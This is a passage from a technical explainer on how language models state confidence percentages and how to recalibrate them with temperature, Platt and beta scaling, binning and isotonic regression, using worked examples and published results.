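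o3 lowered its confidence much more on the hard questions, but it was underconfident on the easy ones. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer, o3's average confidence on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90%. It did so even though o3 gave no such explanations.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists accuracy and root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error for newer models. RMS error is the square root of the average squared gap across groups, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The invented sample has an RMS error of 12.1 points and an ECE of 11.5. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale's figures from May 2026. For GPT-5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, the table uses February 2026 figures from an earlier version of the article.

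| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |

The last column adds accuracy and calibration error to give a rough estimate of average stated confidence. For the four models that Han and colleagues tested, this sum was within 3 points of the average confidence on this exam. If the same holds here, most of these models were between 80% and 97% confident on average, whether they got 6% of the questions right or 46%. Calibration errors fell mainly because accuracy rose.

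Some models on the leaderboard are less overconfident. After the leaderboard's September 2026 update, the lowest calibration error was 20 points, for a model with 46.5% accuracy. The most accurate model, at 54.8%, still had an error of 39 points. Scale Labs reports 46.1% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries, but no calibration error.

This exam probably exaggerates everyday overconfidence. Its organisers kept questions that several leading models had failed, so they selected for mistakes, including confident ones. Errors in the answer key also lower measured accuracy. According to the Wikipedia article, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's own team partly replicated this.

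### Whether higher percentages mean better answers

Xiong and colleagues also measured how well the percentages rank answers, using a plain one-turn prompt on eight tasks.

| Model | Average ECE | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 | 0.465 (law) | 0.561 (business ethics) |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 | 0.463 (SVAMP arithmetic) | 0.575 (business ethics) |
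| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 | 0.485 (sport) | 0.714 (dates) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 | 0.432 (sport) | 0.650 (GSM8K arithmetic) |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 | 0.520 (counting objects) | 0.810 (GSM8K arithmetic) |

GPT-4 had the best average, but model size alone does not explain the differences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, ranked its answers no better than Vicuna, with 13 billion. Task type does not reliably predict performance either. GSM8K and SVAMP both consist of arithmetic word problems, but GPT-4's AUROC was 0.81 on one and 0.57 on the other.

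More recent AUROC values vary just as much. Qwen3-32B averaged 0.661 over the four classification tasks of Merdjanovska and colleagues. Results range roughly from Gemma3-12B's near-chance value on ARC to the small Llama model's 0.92 on TriviaQA. Stated percentages therefore carry some ranking information, usually weak, for many combinations of model and task, but none for others. A user can't predict the AUROC for a new combination from these results without grading some answers.

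Widely spread percentages can also be poorly calibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3 spread its percentages evenly over almost the whole scale, while o1 gave most answers high percentages. But Han and colleagues saw no clear relation between confidence and accuracy across the ten bins. When they replaced every percentage with a random number from 0 to 100, o3's calibration error rose from 34 to 36, which was not a significant difference, and o1's fell from 83 to 45.

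Even so, o3's average confidence was 84% on the easy set and 55% on the hard one, so its percentages did reflect which set a question came from. On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, a model can raise its AUROC by being less confident on the hard ones, even if it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones within either group.

### Why the numbers are high and round

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people write about confidence, since people also favour multiples of 5 and high percentages. Dai and Wang's results with unusual ranges fit this explanation, as do the token probabilities they report. On a 0–100 scale, multiples of 5 made up 92% of the probability among Llama 4 Maverick's most likely tokens and 94% among Qwen3-235B's. Imitation explains the round numbers convincingly, but it explains the high ones less convincingly because 50 and 60 are also round.

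Preference training may raise the percentages that models state. Developers reward a model for replies that human raters prefer, and raters may well prefer answers that sound sure. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, cite earlier work in which models were often more overconfident after such training than before. Their own experiments do not test this, since they studied only instruction-tuned models. As a next step, they propose comparing the same model at different stages of training.

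The researchers tested where in a model the inflation arises. They had two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer a question and then give a confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and compared the model's internal activity in the two cases. To measure how strongly the model favoured high confidence, they subtracted its average score for a set of low numbers (from 0 to 30) from its average score for a set of high ones (from 70 to 99). They then focused on cases where the model favoured high numbers much more strongly after its own wrong answer than after the correct one.

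The difference came mainly from a small group of units in the middle and later layers. On two sets of factual questions, cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74 to 79% of the bias toward high numbers. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten most important units were the same on all three question sets. Weakening these units while Llama was producing its confidence reduced its ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.020 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. The gains were smaller on MMLU, where the best setting cut ECE by about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama. A check on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results on factual questions.

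This is good evidence that much of the inflation in small models comes from a general tendency to write high numbers, since the same units are involved whatever the subject. It does not explain how training produced that tendency. The correction requires access to the model's internals, so anyone who receives only text cannot use it.

### The habits of reasoning models

Reasoning models show a similar pattern, and training them to be calibrated may not remove it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and the percentages clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

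They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that depends on its confidence c and on the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = z − (c − z)².

An answer given at 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong. This training lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. Wang, Luo and colleagues explain the result by showing that reinforcement learning can only learn from percentages that the model writes. If the model writes a value with probability π, the training signal for that value is at most π times the difference in expected reward between the best and worst values. A model that writes 40% once in a thousand responses will therefore learn very slowly that 40% would have been a better choice. It can still improve its ECE by moving from one high value it often writes to another.

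Finlay and colleagues did raise AUROC with a reward of this kind. Their preliminary training on a fixed format may have given their models a wider range of percentages to start from, though neither paper tests that explanation. It would fit the remedy proposed by Wang, Luo and colleagues, who fine-tune the model on responses with percentages spread over the scale before they begin reinforcement learning. The target percentage for each response is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. Starting from the fine-tuned model improved both calibration and ranking for the five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

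### Breaking ties with token probabilities

A user who cannot retrain the model may still be able to recover some of the detail that heaping hides. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit that could have stood in each place. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these probabilities in a method they call *verbalization logprobs*. It replaces the written number with

Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d),

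where both sums run over the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit has an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the units digit has a 70% chance of being 5 and a 30% chance of being 0. The first sum is 88 and the second is 3.5, so the written 95 becomes 91.5. Another 95, written with less hesitation over the first digit, would get a higher value, and the two answers would no longer be tied.

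The formula is an approximation because it treats the two digits as independent, but the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit the model has just written. It also covers only two-digit numbers, so a stated 100 needs separate treatment.

On Qwen3-32B, the method increased the number of different confidence values per task from at most 12 to between 630 and 2,227. In the film-review test, a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to set aside 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. But average AUROC over the four tasks rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The digit probabilities therefore make it easier to choose a cut-off but add little information about which answers are right, and the resulting numbers still need recalibration.

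The method also needs token probabilities, which Merdjanovska and colleagues say OpenAI, Claude and Amazon Bedrock do not return. With text alone, a user can ask for the answer and confidence four times and average the percentages. That gave an AUROC of 0.678 in the same tests, at about four times the cost of asking once. Asking for two guesses in a single reply did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.689, and cost about a third more than asking for one, but the percentages were as crowded as before.

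## Fitting a smooth curve: temperature, Platt and beta scaling

A smooth curve turns any stated percentage into an estimated probability of being right, using only one, two or three fitted numbers. Every graded answer helps to fit these numbers, so answers with the common percentages near the top of the scale also help to recalibrate the rarer ones. The drawback is that the user has to assume the curve's shape.

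The invented calibration set below is closer to real data than the earlier three-value sample. Most of its stated confidences are near the top of the scale, and accuracy does not rise steadily with confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 20 points |
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 25 points |
| 90% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 35 points |
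| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 20 points |

The average stated confidence is 91% and the accuracy is 66.5%. Every stated value is higher than the accuracy of the answers given at that value, so the ECE equals the difference between the two averages, 0.245. The AUROC is about 0.64. Answers at 90% were right less often than answers at 80%, but with only 40 and 30 answers, chance could easily produce this 5-point difference, and a smooth rising curve does not reproduce it.

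### Log-odds and the problem with 100%

Smooth recalibration methods usually work with *log-odds* instead of percentages. The odds of an event with probability c are c/(1 − c), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 80, 90, 95 and 99% have log-odds of 1.39, 2.20, 2.94 and 4.60. The step from 95% to 99% is longer on this scale than the step from 50% to 80%, so log-odds spread out the high percentages that models usually state. Log-odds also have no upper or lower limit, so a method can divide or shift them by any amount and still get a probability between 0 and 100%.

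A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, which stay infinite when divided by a temperature. The usual remedy is *clipping*, which is already needed to compute log loss. It replaces 100% with a slightly lower value and 0% with a slightly higher one. In the example set, 100% can be replaced with 99% because the model never wrote 99% itself. If a model writes both 99% and 100%, clipping at 99.5% keeps them distinct. Like Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-30B wrote 100 more often than any other value in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), so clipping affects a large part of the calibration set for some models.

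### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by one fitted number, the scaling temperature T:

ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T).

A temperature T above 1 pulls every percentage toward 50%, and a T below 1 pushes it away from 50%. T is separate from the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. To fit T, a program searches for the value with the lowest log loss on the calibration set, which is the value that makes the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

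For the example set, the best T is about 3.7. A stated 95% has log-odds of 2.94, and dividing by 3.7 gives 0.80, which corresponds to a probability of 69%. The five stated values of 100, 95, 90, 80 and 50% become about 78, 69, 65, 59 and 50%.

The same T applies to all five stated confidences. Matching the observed accuracy exactly would take a T of 3.3 for the answers at 100%, 3.5 for those at 95%, 10.9 for those at 90% and 3.4 for those at 80%. The T values for 100%, 95% and 80% are close, so a single T fits those answers well. At 90%, the fitted map is 10 points above the observed accuracy. At 50%, no T can improve the fit, because the logit of 50% is zero and dividing it by T leaves it unchanged.

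Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, describe a case where this kind of correction is exactly right. If a classifier receives k copies of the same well-calibrated evidence and treats them as independent, its log-odds are k times too large, and dividing them by k restores the correct probabilities. By this analogy, a model with a T of 3.7 is as overconfident as one that counts each piece of evidence almost four times.

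Some researchers choose T to minimise ECE instead of log loss, as *Provable Limits* did. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, allow either. On the example set, minimising ECE (treating each stated value as its own group) gives a T of about 3.5, and minimising log loss gives about 3.7. But the two targets can conflict. When Wang, Szarvas and colleagues scaled the percentages of Claude 3 on an emotion-labelling task, ECE fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, but log loss rose from 2.11 to 2.30. Log loss is usually the safer target because it doesn't depend on how the answers are grouped and has a single minimum that a program can find reliably.

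### How the clipping value changes the map

Clipping can change the result a great deal. The table shows temperature scaling on the example set with three ways of counting a stated 100%.

| 100% counted as | Fitted T | 100% becomes | 95% becomes | 90% becomes | 80% becomes | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.7 | 78% | 69% | 65% | 59% | 0.611 |
| 99.9% | 4.8 | 81% | 65% | 61% | 57% | 0.610 |
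| 99.9999999% | 13.4 | 82% | 55% | 54% | 53% | 0.622 |

The last row uses an offset of one billionth, a common way to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With this offset, a stated 100% has log-odds of 20.7, and T must be about 15 to reduce that to the log-odds of 80%. The fitted T gets most of the way to 15 because 60 answers depend on it, and this pushes the other stated values toward 50%. A stated 95% becomes 55%, although 70% of the answers stated at 95% were right.

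Log loss is enough to rule out the last row but not to choose between the first two. A user with more graded answers can try several clipping values and keep the one with the lowest log loss on held-out answers. The record of the fitted parameters should include the clipping value, because applying T = 4.8 to percentages clipped at 99% would give a different map. The step functions in the next section avoid this problem because they use only the order of the percentages.

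### Why temperature scaling cannot cross 50%

Temperature scaling never moves a percentage from one side of 50% to the other. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* uses this to prove a lower bound on the error that remains when every stated confidence is above 50% and the model's accuracy is below 50%.

1. If c > ½, then logit(c) > 0.
2. Dividing a positive number by a positive T leaves it positive, so every corrected confidence ĉ is still above ½. The average of the corrected confidences is therefore above ½ too.
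3. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. That average is at least as large as the absolute value of the average gap, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the second but not in the first:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |conf_b − acc_b| ≥ |Σ (n_b / n) · (conf_b − acc_b)| = |average ĉ − A|.

4. Since the average ĉ is above ½ and A is below ½, ECE > ½ − A for every possible T.

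Temperature scaling cannot move a percentage from above 50% to below it. If a model gave only percentages above 50% and was right on 8% of questions, as o1 was on Humanity's Last Exam, its ECE would stay above 0.42 after scaling. The limit also applies to a single stated value. If a model is right on 40% of the answers it labels 70%, scaling leaves a gap of more than 10 points there, even if the model's overall accuracy is well above one half.

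In such cases, the search for T often has no proper end. Write β for 1/T. At β = 0, where every output is 50%, the slope of the log loss is

−(1/n) Σ logit(cᵢ) · (yᵢ − ½).

When all the log-odds are positive, this slope is positive if the log-odds of the right answers add up to less than half of the total. Log loss then rises as β increases from zero, so the best T is infinite and the program stops at the upper limit its user has set. *Provable Limits* capped T at 100, a value that turns even a stated 99% into 51%. A fitted T at the edge of its range, which does occur with small models on hard questions, is a sign that temperature scaling is the wrong tool.

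### Platt scaling and its offset

*Platt scaling* adds a second number:

ĉ = σ(a · logit(c) + b).

The slope a does the work of 1/T, and the offset b moves all the log-odds up or down together. In terms of odds,

new odds = e^b × (old odds)^a.

For the example set, the fitted values are a ≈ 0.41 and b ≈ −0.47. A stated 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Raising 19 to the power 0.41 gives about 3.4. Multiplying that by e^(−0.47), or 0.62, gives odds of about 2.1 to 1, which is 68%. The five values become 81, 68, 61, 53 and 38%.

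With the offset, the map can cross 50%. Here the crossing point is a stated 76%, so any percentage lower than that becomes less than even odds, and the answers at 50% finally move toward their observed accuracy of 30%. The offset also solves the case in the proof. If a model always writes 95% and is right 30% of the time, a slope of 1 and an offset of −3.79 turn every 95% into 30%. (Many other pairs of a and b would do the same, because a single stated value can't determine both.)

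The offset has another useful effect. At the lowest log loss, the slope with respect to b is zero, which means

(1/n) Σ (ĉᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.

The average corrected confidence therefore equals the accuracy on the calibration set. Temperature scaling does not guarantee this. On the example set, its average output is 68.3%, while the accuracy is 66.5%.

Platt scaling preserves the order of the stated percentages if the slope a is positive, as it was for all 22 combinations of model and question set in *Provable Limits*. A negative slope would mean that higher percentages went with lower accuracy on the calibration set. Reversing the order on that evidence would be rash, especially with few answers. It is safer to set a to zero, which gives every answer the model's overall accuracy, and to conclude that the percentages carry no usable information.

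### Two methods called Platt scaling

Papers use "Platt scaling" for two different curves. The original method, from 1999, was for support vector machines, a type of classifier. As *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains, their scores are signed distances from the boundary between two categories. These scores can be any positive or negative number, so the method fits σ(a · score + b) to them directly. Stated percentages lie between 0 and 100%, and researchers can either convert them to log-odds first or use them as they are, which gives the two curves.

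The choice between log-odds and raw percentages as the input to Platt scaling matters most when the percentages are already right. With log-odds, setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves every percentage unchanged. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) uses log-odds for this reason. With raw percentages, no values of a and b leave them all unchanged, so Platt scaling alters percentages that needed no correction. Kull and colleagues show that this can make them worse calibrated than before.

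*Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty of models that return only text, fits its "Platt scaling" to the raw stated confidence. For the example set, the best such curve has a slope of 4.29 and turns the five values into 75, 71, 66, 56 and 26%. Its log loss is 0.611, the same as for temperature scaling, and it needs no clipping. Raw percentages can therefore be a reasonable choice, but comparing two papers requires knowing which version each one used.

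Software settings can matter more than the choice of scale. *Pinocchio* uses scikit-learn's logistic regression with C = 1.0, which adds a penalty for steep slopes. If the example's percentages are entered as numbers between 0 and 1, this penalty cuts the slope from 4.29 to 1.59. The map becomes 70, 68, 66, 63 and 51%, losing most of the difference between the highest and lowest values. With log-odds, the same penalty changes the slope only from 0.414 to 0.408, because log-odds cover a wider range and need a smaller slope. Users who fit raw percentages can avoid the problem by turning off the penalty or entering the percentages as numbers from 0 to 100.

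### Beta calibration

*Beta calibration* has three fitted numbers:

ĉ = σ(a · ln c − b · ln(1 − c) + d).

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out that the two simpler methods are special cases of beta scaling. If a = b, the first two terms combine into a · logit(c), and the result is Platt scaling on log-odds. If d is also zero, it is temperature scaling. Any logistic regression program can fit the curve, with ln c and −ln(1 − c) as inputs. Both a and b should be at least zero, or the curve may fall as confidence rises. If one comes out negative, Kull and colleagues suggest setting it to zero and refitting the rest.

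The method is named after the beta distribution, which it assumes the stated percentages follow. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, explains that the original Platt curve is correct when the scores of each class (here, right and wrong answers) follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Percentages can't follow a normal distribution, because it has no upper or lower limit. Beta distributions run from 0 to 1, and assuming one for right answers and another for wrong ones leads to the formula above.

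Separate values of a and b let the curve bend differently at the two ends of the scale. Near 100%, ln c is almost zero, so b and d determine the curve there, while a matters mainly at lower percentages. On the example set, the fit gives a ≈ 1.09, b ≈ 0.34 and d ≈ −0.18.

| | 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 80 | 70 | 55 | 60 | 30 | | | |
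| No correction | 100 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 0.245 | 0.270 | 0.929 |
| Temperature scaling | 78 | 69 | 65 | 59 | 50 | 0.040 | 0.211 | 0.611 |
| Platt scaling | 81 | 68 | 61 | 53 | 38 | 0.035 | 0.209 | 0.607 |
| Beta calibration | 80 | 69 | 62 | 53 | 33 | 0.031 | 0.209 | 0.606 |

The log loss without correction treats a stated 100% as 99%. All the scores come from the same 200 answers used for fitting, so they overstate how well the methods perform, especially those with more parameters. Still, the first parameter clearly accounts for nearly all the improvement.

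These 200 answers give weak evidence for the offset that Platt scaling adds to temperature scaling, and none for the third parameter that beta calibration adds. Even a useless extra parameter would lower the total log loss over the 200 answers by about 0.5 on average, by fitting chance variation. The offset lowers it by 0.86, but 0.67 of that comes from the ten answers at 50%. The third parameter lowers it by another 0.10.

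The evidence for beta calibration comes mainly from ordinary classifiers. Kull and colleagues compared methods on 41 datasets, using classifiers that often push their scores toward 0 or 1. With one of these, the original version of AdaBoost, beta calibration had an average rank of 1.27 for log loss, where 1 is best. Platt scaling on raw scores averaged 2.41, a step function 3.12, and no correction 3.20. But much of beta calibration's advantage may come from replacing raw scores with logarithms, which Platt scaling on log-odds also does. Psychologists and forecasting researchers had already used this two-parameter method under the name *linear-in-log-odds* calibration.

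Those classifiers also produce many different scores, while a language model may use only eight, nearly all of them high, which leaves little data at the low end to determine beta scaling's third parameter. Platt scaling on log-odds seems the best default of the three for stated percentages. Temperature scaling is reasonable when there are very few graded answers and accuracy is well above 50%. None of the three can fit an irregular pattern, such as a model that is reliable at 80% and 95% but not at 90%.

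### Scaling several guesses or a full distribution

When a prompt asks for several guesses, each with a probability, temperature scaling can adjust the whole list. Tian and colleagues raise each probability pᵢ to a fitted power β and then divide by the total:

p̂ᵢ = pᵢ^β / Σ pⱼ^β.

With only two possible answers, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the new odds are (p/(1 − p))^β, so this is ordinary temperature scaling with β = 1/T. With more answers, a β below 1 makes the probabilities more even and a β above 1 makes them more lopsided. The answers stay in the same order, so the model's best guess does not change. To fit β, a program minimises the average of −ln p̂ over the questions, where p̂ is the new probability of the correct answer.

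However, scaling can change the order between questions. Suppose one list gives 60% and 40% to two answers, and another gives 62% to the best answer and 19% to each of two others. With β = ½, the 60% becomes 55% and the 62% becomes 47%, because scaling raises the percentages of two other answers in the second list but only one in the first. So although a single increasing curve leaves AUROC unchanged, scaling a whole list can raise or lower it.

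The 50% limit also changes. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of all k possibilities approach 1/k, so the best guess in a list of four can fall toward 25% but no lower. If a model's best guess out of two labels is right 30% of the time, scaling the list can't bring its confidence below 50%, so the user needs an offset.

In the earlier example of an open question, the model gave Canberra 80% and Sydney 15%, which leaves 5% for everything else. With β = ½, the result for Canberra depends on what happens to that 5%:

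| Treatment of the remaining 5% | Canberra before scaling | Canberra after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a third possibility, "something else" | 80% | 59% |
| Drop it and scale only the two guesses | 84% | 70% |
| Treat everything except Canberra as one possibility | 80% | 67% |

Tian and colleagues give the general formula but do not specify which treatment they used. Dropping the remainder means assuming that one of the listed guesses is right. If the correct answer isn't listed, it gets no probability, and the log loss for that question is infinite. Keeping "something else" as an option solves this, but it needs a small minimum probability when the listed guesses add up to 100%. The third treatment ignores how the model divided the rest of the probability, but it returns the problem to one stated confidence per answer, so a user can apply Platt scaling with its offset. This is probably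 the most practical choice for open questions.

Probabilities for a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative", should add up to 1 because no other answer is possible, but they often don't. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues found that more than 95% of the distributions from Claude 2 and Claude 3 had the right total on tasks with two and six labels. For Mixtral, an open model, the share was 75% with two labels, 74% with six and 58% with 60. The formula corrects a wrong total. If all the probabilities are 20% too large, each pᵢ^β is too large by the same factor, and the division removes it. This correction doesn't suit open questions, where the missing probability may belong to unlisted answers.

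### The double-softmax error

Applying temperature scaling to a full distribution invites a particular mistake. Neural classifiers produce a score zᵢ for each label, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ).

Temperature scaling for a classifier with scores z computes softmax(z/T). A language model that states its probabilities as text provides no scores, so a programmer may substitute the stated probabilities p and compute softmax(p/T). Wang, Szarvas and colleagues call this *re-softmaxing*, because the stated probabilities already serve as softmax outputs.

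The second softmax flattens the distribution severely. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so every e^(pᵢ) lies between 1 and e, or about 2.72. With K labels and T = 1, a label gets the most when its stated probability is 1 and the others are 0, and the least when another label has the 1. The result q therefore satisfies

1/(K − 1 + e) ≤ qᵢ ≤ e/(K − 1 + e).

With two labels, every confidence ends up between 27% and 73%. With six, the maximum is 35%, and with 60 it is 4.4%, even if the model was certain of its answer.

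The fitted temperature then compensates for the flattening, which makes it misleading. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, the mistaken procedure gave T = 0.31 for Mixtral. A T below 1 normally means that a model is underconfident, but Mixtral was overconfident. When Wang, Szarvas and colleagues took logarithms first, they got T = 1.39, which correctly indicates overconfidence.

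Their repair is to use ln pᵢ as the score:

softmax(ln p / T)ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

This is the power formula of Tian and colleagues with β = 1/T. The paper adds a constant to the logarithms and reports that the constant's value makes no difference. This is because the constant cancels in the division.

Wang, Szarvas and colleagues tested the repair on IMDB, on Emotion (short texts with six emotion labels) and on Massive (requests to a voice assistant with 60 labels). They fitted T on 2,000 to 5,000 examples per task and measured the results on separate test sets. The figures below are for Mixtral at a sampling temperature of 0.

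| Task | Labels | Accuracy | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 93.2% | 1.39 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.334 | 0.276 |
| Emotion | 6 | 51.4% | 1.75 | 16.9% | 4.9% | 2.637 | 1.979 |
| Massive | 60 | 68.9% | 1.65 | 15.3% | 10.0% | 3.374 | 2.458 |

Scaling helped on all three tasks, but an ECE of 10% remained on Massive. The log losses on Emotion and Massive are still high. On Emotion, Mixtral's corrected distributions score worse than giving all six emotions the same probability, which would produce a log loss of ln 6, or 1.79.

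Stated probabilities of 0 are probably the cause. The researchers' program adds one billionth to every probability before taking the logarithm, so an answer that gave the correct label a probability of 0 has a log loss of about 20.7 before scaling, and still around 12 after division by a T of 1.75. A modest number of such answers can make up most of the average loss.

It may also explain why the mistaken procedure often scored better than the repaired one in the same paper. On the examples that all three models answered usably, the mistaken procedure had a lower log loss in all nine combinations of model and task, and a lower ECE in five. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues reply that the mistaken procedure is still not a correct calibration procedure, and they point to its misleading temperatures. That alone would not persuade a user who cares only about the corrected percentages.

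The mistaken procedure never gives a label a probability close to zero. For Mixtral on Emotion, where the fitted T is 0.37, a label with a stated 0% gets about 5%, even when another label has a stated 100%. If the label stated at 0% is the correct one, the loss is about 3 instead of 12. The advantage in log loss therefore probably comes from this accidental minimum probability. Setting a minimum deliberately, such as 0.1% or 1%, before taking logarithms might give most of the same benefit, though the paper does not test this.

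A better reason to avoid the second softmax is that no T leaves calibrated percentages unchanged. The original Platt curve on raw percentages has the same fault, and with two labels, softmax(p/T) equals σ((2p − 1)/T), which is that curve with its midpoint fixed at 50%. At T = 0.31, a stated 99% becomes 96%, but 90% becomes 93% and 80% becomes 87%. The procedure lowers the highest values and raises the ones below them, whether or not the graded answers justify it.

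## Fitting a table or a step function, and how many graded answers it takes

The simplest calibration map is a lookup table that replaces each stated percentage with the accuracy observed at that percentage. In the 200-answer example, it changes 100, 95, 90, 80 and 50% to 80, 70, 55, 60 and 30%, respectively. The table needs no log-odds or clipping value, and it can follow any pattern in the data. But each entry depends only on the answers stated at that percentage, and the table has no entry for percentages missing from the calibration set. It can also reverse the order of the percentages, as it does here by giving an answer stated at 90% a lower probability than one stated at 80%.

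### A table for phrases

A smooth curve can't take words as input, so Tian and colleagues used a table for their confidence phrases. They computed each phrase's accuracy on four fifths of the questions and tested the values on the remaining fifth. The figures below are averages over their five models.

| Question set | ECE with survey values | ECE with fitted table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.086 | 0.065 |
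| SciQ | 0.175 | 0.050 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.349 | 0.098 |

The table lowered ECE in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The exceptions were GPT-4 and Claude 1 on TriviaQA, where the survey values already had an ECE of about 0.05. But the area under the accuracy–coverage curve also fell in 13 of the 15 combinations, mostly by less than 0.03. A likely cause is that the table doesn't enforce the natural order of the phrases, so two phrases with similar accuracy can end up in the wrong order by chance.

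Rare phrases need a fallback probability. Tian and colleagues kept the survey value for any phrase that the model used on fewer than 1/N of the N calibration questions. Taken literally, this threshold is one use, so a phrase that appeared once in 800 answers would get a probability of 0 or 100%. A minimum of 20 or 30 uses would be safer.

In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) object to giving each phrase one fixed probability, because people use a phrase such as "high confidence" for a range of probabilities and disagree about where the range lies. They represent each phrase as a distribution instead. Their objection is strong against survey values, which depend on what people mean by a phrase, but weaker against a fitted table, which records only how often the model was right when it used the phrase.

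### Histogram binning

*Histogram binning* groups neighbouring confidence values and replaces each answer's confidence with the accuracy of its group. The groups, or bins, can have equal width or hold roughly equal numbers of answers. This method suits scores that rarely repeat, because a table with one entry per score would have only one answer in most entries.

When the stated percentages cluster on a few values, bins with equal numbers of answers give nearly the same result as the table. The example can't be divided into four bins of 50 answers, because 60 answers share the value 100% and another 60 share 95%. Cutting at the nearest possible points gives bins of 60, 60, 40 and 40 answers. Three contain a single stated value, and the last combines 80% and 50% at an accuracy of 52.5%. Ten bins of equal width do worse, because they put the two most common values, 95% and 100%, in the same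 bin and turn both into 75%.

A related method from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) fits a smooth curve, then averages the curve's outputs within each bin. For ordinary scores, this needs far fewer graded examples than histogram binning because all the examples help fit the curve. It adds little for heaped percentages. If every bin holds one stated value, the average is the curve's output at that value, so the result is the same as Platt scaling.

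### Isotonic regression

*Isotonic regression* keeps the table's flexibility but does not let the output fall as confidence rises. If n_k answers have the k-th stated value, counting from the lowest, and their accuracy is a_k, it chooses outputs g_k that minimise

Σ n_k (g_k − a_k)², subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … ≤ g_K.

The *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm finds the solution by merging neighbours that are in the wrong order.

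1. Start with one block for each stated value, in rising order. In the example, the accuracies are 30, 60, 55, 70 and 80%.
2. Compare each block with the next. The block for 50% is below the one for 80%, so both stay.
3. The block for 80% was right 60% of the time and the block for 90% only 55%, so the algorithm merges them. Together they have 18 + 22 = 40 correct answers out of 70, or 57.1%.
4. After a merge, compare the new block with the one before it. Since 30% is below 57.1%, nothing changes.
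5. Continue upwards. The remaining accuracies, 70% and 80%, are already in order.

The map therefore turns 50, 80, 90, 95 and 100% into 30, 57.1, 57.1, 70 and 80%. Step 4 matters when a merge creates a new violation. If six of the ten answers at 50% had been right, the first block would be at 60%, above the merged block's 57.1%, and the algorithm would combine all three confidence levels into one block with 46 correct answers out of 80.

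Merging confidence values loses distinctions between answers. In *Provable Limits*, isotonic regression fitted on 200 graded answers per task reduced the number of distinct confidence values from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases. A user who wants to set aside the least confident answers then has fewer cut-offs to choose from.

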